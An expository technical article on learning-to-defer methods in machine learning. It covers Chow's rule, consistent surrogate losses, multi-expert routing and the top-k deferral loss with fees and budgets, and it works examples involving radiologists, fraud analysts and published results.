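# Learning to defer to several experts at once under a budget

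## Deferring to a single expert

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods for deciding, for each input, whether a model should answer or pass the input to a person or another model. In a typical case, a hospital uses a model to read chest X-rays. The system either lets the model read a scan alone or passes the scan to one of several radiologists, who differ in skill and in the price of their time. Methods published before 2025 almost always chose only one model or person for each input. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) introduced top-k deferral, in which the system chooses k of them. The paper's example is the tumour board, where radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons review the same patient. When several readers may see one scan, their fees add up and their answers can conflict, so the system must also decide how many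 readers to use for each scan and how to combine their answers.

An *entity* is anything the system can ask for an answer: the main model, another model or a person. Where one network learns to predict and to defer together, each class label also counts as an entity. An *expert* is an entity outside the main model, human or machine, that the system can consult for a fixed price, its *fee*. The *rejector* is the learned function that gives every entity a score for every input. Under *top-1 deferral*, the input goes to the entity with the highest score. The *cost* of asking entity j about an input x with true answer y is

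$$\mu_j(x,y) = \alpha_j \cdot \text{error}_j(x,y) + \beta_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the fee and $\alpha_j$ sets how heavily a mistake by that entity weighs. In classification the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With $\alpha_j = 1$, a fee of 0.05 means that twenty consultations cost as much as one mistake.

### Chow's rule and the price of an expert

The oldest form of the problem has no expert in it. A classifier either answers or abstains, and abstaining has a fixed price c. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for this choice, and a few lines are enough to derive it. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a right answer cost nothing. If class y has probability $p(y \mid x)$, then answering y costs $1 - p(y \mid x)$ on average. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, at an expected cost of $1 - \max_y p(y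 \mid x)$. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when this is no more than c, that is, when

$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the classifier answers only when its top class has a probability of at least 0.8. With two classes, the classifier never abstains if the penalty is above 0.5, because the top class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

Chow's penalty for abstaining is the same for every input, because his set-up doesn't describe what happens after the classifier abstains. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) modelled that next step and coined the name "learning to defer". Their model can output PASS, which hands the decision to someone downstream, and its training takes that person's behaviour into account.

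In terms of Chow's rule, deferral replaces the constant c with the expert's expected cost. Taking $\alpha = 1$ and writing m for the expert's answer, the system should answer by itself when

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) < P(m \ne y \mid x) + \beta$$

and should defer otherwise. Suppose the model's top class for a scan has a probability of 0.70, so that answering has an expected cost of 0.30. A radiologist who reads 90% of such scans correctly, for a fee of 0.05, has an expected cost of 0.15, and the scan should go to the radiologist. If the radiologist is right on only 72% of such scans, the cost is 0.33. The model should then keep the scan even though the radiologist is slightly more accurate.

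With no fee, the rule reduces to deferring when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the top class. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this rule optimal in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. All of this assumes access to the true class probabilities, which real models lack. For a fixed and imperfect classifier, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, restate Chow's rule as a difference in expected loss. The system defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee.

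### Why the true loss needs a substitute

The loss that a deferral system should minimise is easy to write down. For one expert it is

$$\ell(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}] + \mu(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{defer}]$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's answer and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Training on it directly fails for a simple reason. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight of the network moved slightly, and then moves the weights downhill. The deferral loss depends only on which score is highest. After a slight change of the weights the same score is nearly always still the highest, so the loss stays where it was and the gradient is zero. At the rare point where two scores swap places the loss jumps, and there it has no gradient at all.

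Practitioners therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function of the scores that replaces the discontinuous deferral loss. In ordinary classification, the usual surrogate is cross-entropy. If a surrogate has its minimum in the wrong place, a network can minimise it and still send scans to the wrong reader. The standard of comparison is the *Bayes-optimal rule*, the decision rule with the lowest expected loss given the true probabilities. For one expert, this is the comparison of expected costs derived from Chow's rule. A surrogate is *consistent* if driving its expected value to the minimum also drives the expected deferral loss to its minimum.

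Basic consistency is a weak guarantee because it concerns the best of all possible functions, while a real network can represent only some of them and learns from limited data. Researchers therefore later looked for *H-consistency bounds*, where H is the family of functions that the network can represent. Such a bound limits the excess deferral loss (the amount above the best achievable in H) by a function of the excess surrogate loss, with a correction for the limits of the family. For the logistic loss, this function is a square root, so halving the guaranteed limit on excess deferral loss requires cutting the excess surrogate loss to a quarter.

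### One-stage training

In one-stage training, a single network learns to classify and to defer at the same time. Madras and colleagues' method was of this kind, but Mozannar and Sontag pointed out that its loss was not consistent, and proposed one that was. They treated deferral as one more class. The network has a score $g_y$ for each label and an extra score $g_\perp$ for deferring, and the highest score decides. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

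$$s_i(x) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{g_k(x)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels and the deferral option. The loss on an example is

$$L_{CE} = -\log s_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp(x)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy and raises the score of the true label. The second raises the deferral score only on examples the expert got right.

To prove consistency, let q be the probability that the expert is right on inputs like x. Averaged over such inputs, the loss weights the logarithm of each label's share by $p(y \mid x)$ and the logarithm of the deferral share by q. These weights add up to $1 + q$, and the average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to them, which gives $p(y \mid x)/(1+q)$ for each label and $q/(1+q)$ for deferral. Because the shares have the same denominator, the deferral score is highest exactly when q exceeds the largest class probability,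 as the Bayes-optimal rule requires. For a scan with class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the shares are about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the system defers.

Mozannar and Sontag also argued that training the classifier separately can waste its capacity. In their toy example, the data fall into two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, while a straight line can separate the classes only in the smaller one. A linear classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. If the classifier and the rejector are trained together, the classifier can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one, and the system does as well as the best possible rule. The argument depends on the classifier being weak, because a model with enough capacity for both groups gains much less from specialising.

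### Two-stage training

The one-stage losses can work poorly when deferring carries a fee. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) showed that a fixed fee adds a term to a common form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, and that this term rewards the network for spreading probability over every label. In a task with 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, if an input's label is certain but the expert is sure to get it wrong, the network's ideal output gives the true label a probability of only 0.1 and each wrong label about 0.009. The true label still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on finite data can easily rank such small values wrongly. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of images in 100 classes, Narasimhan and colleagues paired a small network with a larger one as its expert, and the small network's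 accuracy on its own training data fell significantly as they raised the fee. Mozannar and Sontag's original loss has a tighter form that limits the problem to inputs the expert gets wrong.

The remedy was to keep the fee out of the classifier's training. Narasimhan and colleagues gave two ways of doing this. In *threshold correction*, the system learns estimates of the class probabilities and of the expert's chance of error, with the fee set to zero. The fee enters only afterwards, when the system compares the two sides of the deferral rule, so a hospital could change its fees without retraining anything. The alternative, *rejector training*, freezes the classifier and trains only a deferral score $r(x)$, where a positive score means deferring. The loss is

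$$\mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y]\,\phi(r(x)) + \mu(x,y)\,\phi(-r(x))$$

with $\phi$ a smooth decreasing function. On inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the first term pushes the score up towards deferral. The second pushes it down in proportion to what the expert costs.

In this two-stage training, the main model and the experts stay fixed, and only the rejector learns. It is the only option when the operator cannot retrain the main model, for example because someone else supplies it, and the practical one when retraining would be too expensive, as Soen and colleagues note of modern pretrained models. In the formulation that Montreuil and colleagues use, it also covers tasks other than classification, such as predicting a number, because the cost can contain any non-negative measure of error. One-stage training needs full control over the main model, and it makes most sense for a small model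 that cannot do everything well and can defer to an expert. Montreuil and colleagues define it for classification only, but *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) also gives one-stage losses for predicting a number. Both kinds of training need data about the experts. In their standard forms, they need each expert's answers (or at least the resulting costs) on the training inputs, which for human experts means paying people to label them.

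### Picking one expert from a pool

With several radiologists available, the rejector has to decide both whether to defer and to whom. The Bayes-optimal rule extends easily to this case by choosing the model or radiologist with the lowest expected cost, but finding a good surrogate loss took longer.

Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, trained a classifier jointly with an allocation network that gives each team member a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. During training, the team's probability for a label is the classifier's probability multiplied by its weight, plus the weights of the experts who chose that label. The loss is the cross-entropy of the team's probabilities. After training, the team member with the largest weight answers alone. On 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, with teams of 2 to 20 simulated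 experts, the method improved on a lone classifier by 6.76% on average and on the best single expert by 7.92%. Hemmer and colleagues also tested it on chest X-rays annotated by individual radiologists, which is closer to real use than most experiments in this field.

The results were good, but Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) proved in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that the loss is not consistent. For example, suppose there are three experts, and so many equally likely labels that the classifier is useless. Experts A and B always agree and are right 60% of the time, and C is right in exactly the remaining 40%. The loss is lowest when A and B have a combined weight of 0.6 and C has 0.4. These weights would suit a system that averages its experts, but this one picks the expert with the largest weight. If A and B split their weight evenly, each has 0.3, and every input goes to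 C, the least accurate of the three.

Verma and colleagues proposed two consistent losses instead. One extends the augmented classifier by giving each expert its own deferral score, which the loss raises on the examples that this expert got right. The other, the *one-vs-all* loss, treats each score as a separate yes-or-no question. They differ in how well the scores reveal an expert's reliability. Under the softmax loss, the estimate of the probability that expert j is right is

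$$\frac{s_{\perp j}}{1 - \sum_{i} s_{\perp i}}$$

where $s_{\perp j}$ is that expert's share and the sum runs over all the experts. Two experts with shares of 0.5 and 0.4 would have "probabilities" of 5 and 4, and an error in one expert's share spoils the estimates for the rest. The one-vs-all estimate depends only on the expert's own score and always lies between 0 and 1, although in experiments Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two losses. They also used these estimates to select a set of experts to consult together, an early step beyond top-1 deferral.

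Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, generalised the softmax version to a whole family of losses with H-consistency bounds. With n labels and J experts, number the labels 1 to n and the experts n+1 to n+J, and let $\hat h(x)$ be the entity with the highest score. The one-stage, top-1 deferral loss is

$$\ell^{1s}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\hat h(x) \ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat h(x) \le n] + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mu_{n+j}(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat h(x) = n+j]$$

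Mao's dissertation gives the derivation of the surrogate. Deferring never counts as predicting the true label, so the loss equals

$$\mathbf{1}[\hat h(x) \ne y] + \sum_{j=1}^{J} (1-\mu_{n+j}(x,y))\,\mathbf{1}[\hat h(x) \ne n+j]$$

minus an amount that does not depend on the scores. Every indicator now marks an ordinary classification mistake, and a smooth classification loss can replace each one. Cross-entropy with no fees gives Verma and colleagues' softmax loss, and a single expert brings back Mozannar and Sontag's. The derivation assumes costs between 0 and 1, so the operator has to scale the fees to fit.

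The two-stage counterpart came from Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*. Here the main model is a single entity, number 1, and the experts follow as 2 to J+1. If $\hat r(x)$ is the entity with the rejector's highest score, the deferral loss is simply the cost of whichever entity the rejector picks:

$$\ell^{2s}(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J+1} \mu_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat r(x) = j]$$

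One version of their surrogate ranks the main model by its highest class score, which is frozen after the first stage, and training adjusts the experts' scores to be above or below it. Montreuil and colleagues start from a variant in which the rejector learns a score for the main model too. The surrogate for this variant pushes up each entity's score in proportion to the total cost of all the others. Their top-k loss sums the same costs over every entity the system selects.

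### Guarantees since 2025

A loss is *realizable H-consistent* if training with it finds a function that makes no deferral mistakes whenever the family H contains one. None of the earlier losses for a pool of experts guaranteed this when the costs came from the experts' errors. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) introduced losses that do. When an expert is right, the older softmax loss pushes both the true label's share and the expert's share towards 1, but they cannot both reach it. The new one-stage loss contains terms of the form $\Psi(s_y + s_{n+j})$, where $\Psi$ is a decreasing function. If expert j is right, the two shares only need to add up to nearly 1, however the network divides them. For more than one expert, the proof excludes the logarithm as a choice of $\Psi$. The choice $\Psi(u) = 1 - u$ qualifies and also has a linear H-consistency bound with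 the factor n + J.

Their tests of the one-stage loss used four image datasets and two simulated experts, each perfect on its own 30% of the classes. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system and, in brackets, the share of inputs that the model handled without deferring.

| Data | Verma and colleagues, softmax or one-vs-all family | *Principled Approaches* | Mao and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
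| CIFAR-10 | 91.85% (62.88%) | 91.98% (66.63%) | 92.21% (38.79%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.13% (39.77%) | 64.93% (49.19%) | 65.39% (34.38%) |
| SVHN | 95.91% (64.66%) | 95.78% (78.93%) | 96.08% (27.11%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.61% (46.96%) | 50.89% (45.56%) | 51.13% (21.68%) |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the paper claims no more than parity on such data, but the differences in workload are large. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the new loss sent 73% of the inputs to experts, compared with 21% for the *Principled Approaches* loss, and gained 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. These tests included no fees for consulting experts. A hospital that pays per reading would have to weigh that gain against the fees for the extra readings. The new losses had a clear advantage on synthetic data for which a perfect rule existed, where they came close to 100% accuracy and the older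 ones did not.

For two-stage training with more than two entities, the guarantee requires that at most one entity be right on any input. This condition is unnecessary with just a main model and one expert. Experts with separate specialities can satisfy it, as the simulated ones did, but two radiologists who both read a scan correctly violate it. Mao and colleagues (2025) list overlapping experts among the cases that need further empirical work.

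Soen and colleagues later studied the two-stage setting with a single expert. They reweight the data twice, once towards inputs on which the model does well and once towards inputs on which the expert does. The system defers when the ratio of the model's weighting to the expert's falls below a threshold. One version of this rule reproduces Chow's rule exactly. In their experiments, the method was competitive with the usual baselines and more robust across different kinds of corrupted data. The operator could also change how often the system deferred by moving the threshold, without retraining.

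## Setting up a top-k problem: entities, fees and budgets

Top-k deferral keeps the entities, costs and rejector of top-1 deferral, but selects several entities for each input. Before training, the operator has to decide which entities are in the pool, how to measure an error, how much weight to give each entity's errors and what fee to assign to each consultation. These choices enter the training loss through the cost $\mu_j$, so a hospital that later changes a fee or hires another radiologist has to train the rejector again. The operator can choose k after training, because the surrogate loss of Montreuil and colleagues is the same for every k.

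### Pool, error measure, weights and fees

In two-stage training, the pool consists of the fixed main model and J experts. The cost of an expert depends only on the input, the true answer and that expert's own answer. The set-up therefore assumes that a radiologist reads a scan the same way regardless of who else reads it. This assumption fits separate readings better than a tumour board, whose members hear each other's opinions before they decide.

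The pool can also include the option of giving no answer. For example, this option could be an entity with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which costs 0.2 on every input. If the other entities are class labels and k is 1, the result is Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2. For larger k the option makes little sense, because a set could contain both "no answer" and a radiologist's reading.

The usual error measure in classification counts all mistakes equally, so it can rank entities badly when some mistakes are worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. In its main setting, wrongly rejecting a customer counts 0.057 times as much as letting a fraud through. Suppose an analyst catches 80% of frauds and wrongly rejects 5% of honest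 applicants. By the usual measure, the analyst's expected error is about 0.052, while a rule that approves everyone has an error of only 0.011. With the unequal weights, the analyst's expected error falls to 0.005 and the rule's stays at 0.011, so the analyst is the better choice if the fee is below about 0.006.

Fees and errors must also be in the same unit. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) ranks methods by mean squared error plus the fees they actually incur, so on its temperature data, fees are in squared degrees. Few operators know what a squared degree is worth to them, so it makes sense to test several fee levels, as that paper does with six. In the house-price task of Montreuil and colleagues, prices are in hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a fee of 0.05 equals an error of $5,000 if $\alpha = 1$ and error is the absolute difference in price.

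### The selection set and the top-k deferral loss

Let $r(x,j)$ be the rejector's score for entity j on input x, and let N be the number of entities in the pool. The *selection set* $\Pi_k(x)$ contains the k entities with the highest scores, where k is any whole number from 1 to N. The *top-k deferral loss* is the sum of their costs:

$$\ell_k(x,y) = \sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} \mu_j(x,y)$$

With k = 1, this is the top-1 loss. Suppose k is 2 and the system selects radiologist A, whose fee is 0.05, and radiologist B, whose fee is 0.04. If A reads the scan correctly and B does not, the loss with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.05 + 1.04 = 1.09, whatever final answer the system gives.

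Top-k selection can choose a different set for each input. With k = 2, for example, it can choose the main model and A for one scan, and the main model and C for another. A model cascade, an older arrangement, runs models in one fixed order until one of them is confident enough, so a cascade that stops after two models has always run the same two. Montreuil and colleagues prove that top-k selection can reproduce the set of models that any cascade runs, given suitable scores and a suitable k for each input. A cascade keeps only the last model's answer, whereas a top-k system can combine all the answers.

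Montreuil and colleagues give three objections to a loss based only on whether the selected set contains the right answer. Such a loss does not account for how reliable the individual experts are, leaves out the fees, and does not split into one term per entity. Fees would be easy to add. The last objection matters most, because their surrogate is built from a separate cost for each entity.

### The best set of k entities

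Write $\bar\mu_j(x)$ for the expected cost of entity j on inputs like x. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so any set S of k entities has the expected loss

$$\sum_{j \in S} \bar\mu_j(x)$$

Suppose S contains entity j and leaves out an entity i with a lower expected cost. Replacing j with i changes the expected loss by $\bar\mu_i(x) - \bar\mu_j(x)$, which is negative, so S was not the best set. The best set therefore consists of the k entities with the lowest expected costs. Choosing it for every input gives the Bayes-optimal top-k rule. Montreuil and colleagues state the two-stage version using the lowest expected cost that any model in the main model's family could reach. When the main model is already fixed, its own expected cost replaces this value.

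Take a scan that the main model and three radiologists could read, with $\alpha = 1$ for all of them:

| Entity | Chance of error | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The best sets follow from the last column:

| k | Best set | Expected loss | Fees included in it |
|---|---|---|---|
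| 1 | A | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 4 | A, B, C, main model | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Each set contains the one before it, so a single ranking of the entities gives the best set for every k.

The ranking depends on how the operator weighs errors against fees. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 for every entity, a mistake costs only twice as much as consulting A, and the expected costs become 0.030 for the main model, 0.052 for B, 0.055 for C and 0.060 for A. The main model, which is free, now ranks first, and A, the most accurate radiologist, ranks last. The weights can also differ between entities, for instance if a hospital considers a mistake by an unsupervised model worse than the same mistake by a radiologist.

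### Why the loss is lowest at k = 1

Costs are never negative, so adding an entity to the set can never reduce the loss. In the example, adding B raises the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.31. Of this increase, 0.04 is the fee the hospital pays for B, and 0.12 is B's chance of error. The loss counts that chance in full, although B's error harms the patient only if it changes the final reading. For the set {A, B}, the loss includes 0.22 expected mistakes, even though the patient receives one reading.

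The top-k deferral loss therefore ranks the entities but gives no reason to ask more than one, so an operator who chose k by this loss would always choose 1. Any reason to ask a second radiologist has to come from how the system combines their answers, and it depends heavily on whether the experts make the same mistakes. The loss does not account for this, since the proof above holds whether or not the experts' errors coincide.

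Other methods score the whole set at once. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) sends a query to a group of language models and chooses the group S that maximises

$$w\,\hat p_S(x) + (1-w)\,(1 - C_S(x))$$

where $\hat p_S(x)$ is the estimated probability that the group's combined answer is right, $C_S(x)$ is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the balance between them. With w = 0.5, an extra model is worth asking if it raises the probability of a right answer by more than it raises the cost. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose the group whose answers together carry the most information about the true label. The strongest models need not form the best group by that measure, because their answers may largely repeat each other.

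These scores suit the purpose of asking several experts better than a sum of individual costs does, but they are harder to work with. Four entities form 15 possible groups and twenty form 1,048,575, so a large pool requires a shortcut. Turkmen and colleagues build the group greedily, one model at a time. Top-k deferral only scores each entity and sorts the scores, leaving the value of a combined answer to a later step.

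### Class labels as entities

In one-stage training, the n class labels take the place of the main model, so the pool has n + J entities. As an entity, each label is a fixed prediction of that class. The label "pneumonia" is right on every scan that shows pneumonia and wrong on all others. Its expected cost, with $\alpha = 1$ and no fee, is 1 minus the probability of pneumonia.

The selection set can therefore mix labels and experts. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labels, numbered 1 and 2, and two experts, numbered 3 and 4. If the top-2 set is {3, 1}, the system consults expert 3 and also counts label 1 as an answer. When the true label is 2 and the expert predicts it correctly, the loss is the expert's fee plus 1 for the wrong label.

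A set can hold several labels as well, although at most one of them can be right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that class probabilities must add up to 1, while the experts' chances of being right need not. Three radiologists can each be right 90% of the time, but the second most probable label cannot have a probability above 0.5. Its expected cost is therefore at least 0.5, so it ranks behind any competent expert with a reasonably low fee.

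Several labels can still rank above an expert who does not know the likely classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Montreuil and colleagues, the pool has ten labels and six simulated experts. Each expert is right 94% of the time on five of the classes and guesses at random on the rest. Suppose an image belongs to one of two classes, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The two labels then have expected costs of 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who knows both classes has an expected cost of at most 0.11 and ranks above both labels. An expert who knows neither is right 10% of the time, so it has an expected cost above 0.90 and ranks below them.

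The meaning of k therefore depends on the setting. In the two-stage setting, a set of k = 3 entities includes at least two paid experts if the main model is the only free entity. In the one-stage setting, all three entities can be labels, in which case the system consults no experts and incurs no fee.

Labels also make unequal mistakes simple to handle. In the fraud example, a wrong "fraud" label always means an honest customer is turned away, and a wrong "honest" label always means a fraud is missed, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.057 for the first label and 1 for the second weights each mistake correctly. An analyst can make either mistake, so no single $\alpha$ is right for the analyst, and the error measure itself has to distinguish the two mistakes.

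### What "budget" can mean

The simplest budget is a limit on the number of entities, which is k itself. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) limits group size this way because a larger group may need more model calls and more checking afterwards. A count measures spending well only when every entity costs about the same.

A second kind of budget is the sum of the fees for one input:

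$$B_k(x) = \sum_{j \in \Pi_k(x)} \beta_j$$

When fees differ, this sum can vary between sets of the same size k. In their two-stage experiments, Montreuil and colleagues set the main model's fee to zero and gave five experts fees of 0.05, 0.045, 0.04, 0.035 and 0.03. The table shows the lowest and highest possible sums for each set size.

| k | Lowest sum of fees | Highest sum of fees |
|---|---|---|
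| 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At k = 2, one input can cost more than three times as much as another. The cheapest pair is the main model and the last expert, and the most expensive is the first two experts. The value of k determines the spending only at k = 6, when the system queries all six entities. Spending would still vary if all the experts charged the same fee, because the main model is free and would be in some sets but not others.

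Montreuil and colleagues report the *expected budget*, which is the average of these sums over all inputs:

$$\bar\beta(k) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[B_k(X)\right]$$

If half of a hospital's scans go to A and B for 0.09 per scan and the other half go to the main model and C for 0.03, the expected budget is 0.06, although no scan costs that amount. An average suits an operator who pays one bill for many inputs, but it does not protect a patient or department that pays for each reading separately. Even with the same rejector and k, the average can rise after deployment if more of the incoming scans are the kind sent to expensive readers.

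Experts' time is often scarcer than money. Alves and colleagues set a separate limit on the number of cases each expert can handle in a batch, such as a day's work. Suppose that A and B have the lowest expected costs on all of a day's 200 scans. Top-2 deferral then sends every scan to both of them, even if A has time for only 50. Raising A's fee would move some scans to other experts, but it would not guarantee that A receives at most 50. Alves and colleagues also argue that fixed fees are unsuitable for teams whose availability changes, since people work shifts and take days off.

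*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses "budget" in the last sense, for the price of collecting the experts' answers for training, before the system goes into use. With standard methods, a hospital with three radiologists and 10,000 training scans has to pay for 30,000 readings. At k = 2, the trained system would then need at most 20,000 readings for the next 10,000 scans.

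## Training one ranking for every value of k

Because the best sets are nested, a rejector that ranks the entities from lowest to highest expected cost is right for every k. Montreuil and colleagues train this ranking with a surrogate loss that does not depend on k.

### From "selected" to "not selected"

The top-k deferral loss sums $\mu_j \mathbf{1}[j \in \Pi_k(x)]$ over all entities. Replacing each indicator with the cross-entropy $-\log s_j(x)$, where $s_j(x)$ is entity j's softmax share of the rejector's scores, would train the ranking backwards. Cross-entropy falls as a share rises, so the loss would be lowest when the entities with the largest costs have the highest scores. In the example of the main model and radiologists A, B and C, the expected costs are 0.30, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.28, so the average loss would be lowest at shares of about 0.34, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.31. The system would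 rank the main model first and A, the entity with the lowest expected cost, last.

Cross-entropy can replace the indicator that an entity is *not* selected, because both fall as the entity's score rises. The derivation therefore begins by rewriting the loss in terms of the entities left out. Let M be the sum of all N costs for an input:

$$M(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mu_j(x,y)$$

Give each entity the weight $M - \mu_j$, which is the total cost of all the others. There are N − k entities outside the selection set, and their weights add up to

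$$\sum_{j \notin \Pi_k(x)} (M - \mu_j) = (N-k)M - \sum_{j \notin \Pi_k(x)} \mu_j$$

The costs inside the set add up to the loss $\ell_k$, so the costs outside it add up to $M - \ell_k$. Substituting this for the last sum and solving for the loss gives

$$\ell_k(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} (M - \mu_j)\,\mathbf{1}[j \notin \Pi_k(x)] - (N-k-1)M$$

Every step so far is exact. In the example, M is 0.89 on average and the four average weights are 0.59, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.61. If the system selects A and B, it leaves out the main model and C, whose weights add up to 1.20. Subtracting (4 − 2 − 1) × 0.89 leaves 0.31, the expected loss of {A, B}. The main text of Montreuil and colleagues has "selected" in one place where it should have "not selected", but their proof has the correct form.

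The next step replaces each indicator with a smooth loss $\Phi_j$ that is low when entity j has a high score, such as $-\log s_j$. The last term, $(N-k-1)M$, contains k but not the scores. Changing the rejector does not change the costs, so training can ignore this term. What remains is the surrogate loss:

$$L(r,x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} (M - \mu_j)\,\Phi_j(r,x)$$

The formula no longer contains k, so a rejector trained once works whether an operator asks one entity or five. This is possible mainly because the best sets are nested, not because of the particular formula. A method that estimated each entity's expected cost separately and then sorted the estimates would also work for every k.

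Collecting the terms by cost gives another way to read the loss:

$$L(r,x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i \sum_{j \ne i} \Phi_j(r,x)$$

Each entity's cost raises the scores of all the others, so an entity that makes many mistakes falls in the ranking.

Montreuil and colleagues present the surrogate as an upper bound on the true loss, up to the dropped constant. This requires $\Phi_j$ to be at least 1 whenever entity j is outside the set. Such an entity has at least k others with scores as high as its own, so its share is at most 1/(k + 1) and $-\log s_j$ is at least $\log(k+1)$. With natural logarithms, that is 1.10 for k = 2 but 0.69 for k = 1, so the bound needs logarithms to base 2 in the top-1 case. Changing the base multiplies the loss by a constant, which does not move its minimum, so the ranking stays the same. The bound is also far from tight, but training depends only on the position of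 the minimum. For k = 2 in the example, the bound's lowest value is 2.80, while the true loss is 0.31.

### The ideal scores

For the logistic loss, $\Phi_j = -\log s_j$, the average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights, as with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The N weights add up to $(N-1)M$, so the ideal share of entity j is

$$s_j^*(x) = \frac{\bar M(x) - \bar\mu_j(x)}{(N-1)\,\bar M(x)}$$

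where the bars mark averages over inputs like x. A lower expected cost always gives a higher share. In the example the weights add up to 2.67, and the ideal shares are about 0.221 for the main model, 0.277 for A, 0.273 for B and 0.228 for C. The order is A, B, C, main model, as it should be.

The margins are thin, however. All four ideal shares are within 0.03 of the 0.25 that an equal split would give. Even an entity that never erred and charged nothing would have an ideal share of at most 1/(N − 1), here one third, and the margins shrink further as the pool grows. It is therefore hard to tell from the loss whether a rejector has learnt the order. A rejector with four equal scores has an average loss of 3.701, compared with 3.688 for the ideal rejector. One that scores B and C equally has a loss only 0.005 above the minimum, although choosing C instead of B at k = 2 raises the expected cost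 by 0.12.

The ideal shares determine relative costs but not absolute ones. Solving the formula for the cost gives $\bar\mu_j / \bar M = 1 - (N-1)s_j^*$, which for A is 0.15/0.89, or about 0.17. Doubling every cost would leave all the shares unchanged. We can therefore use the ranking to decide whom to ask first, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a second opinion is worth its fee.

The logistic loss belongs to a family of losses that *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) studied for ordinary classification. Each loss in the family is a function of the sum of $e^{r(x,i)-r(x,j)}$ over all entities i other than j, which equals $1/s_j - 1$. The table gives four of these losses and the shares that minimize each one in the example.

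| Loss | $\Phi_j$ | Main model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $1/s_j - 1$ | 0.235 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.239 |
| Logistic | $-\log s_j$ | 0.221 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.228 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | $(1 - s_j^q)/q$ | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.207 |
| Mean absolute error | $1 - s_j$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exponential loss makes the shares proportional to the square roots of the weights, which brings them even closer together. Generalised cross-entropy makes the shares proportional to the weights raised to the power 1/(1 − q), where q is a setting between 0 and 1. The margins widen as q rises, and the order stays correct.

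The mean absolute error, by contrast, is linear in the shares, so its minimum gives the whole share to the entity with the largest weight. This determines which entity ranks first but not the order of the rest. Once A's share is nearly 1, the other three entities can be in any order with almost no effect on the loss. The mean absolute error can therefore train a top-1 rejector, but it does not reliably produce a ranking for larger k.

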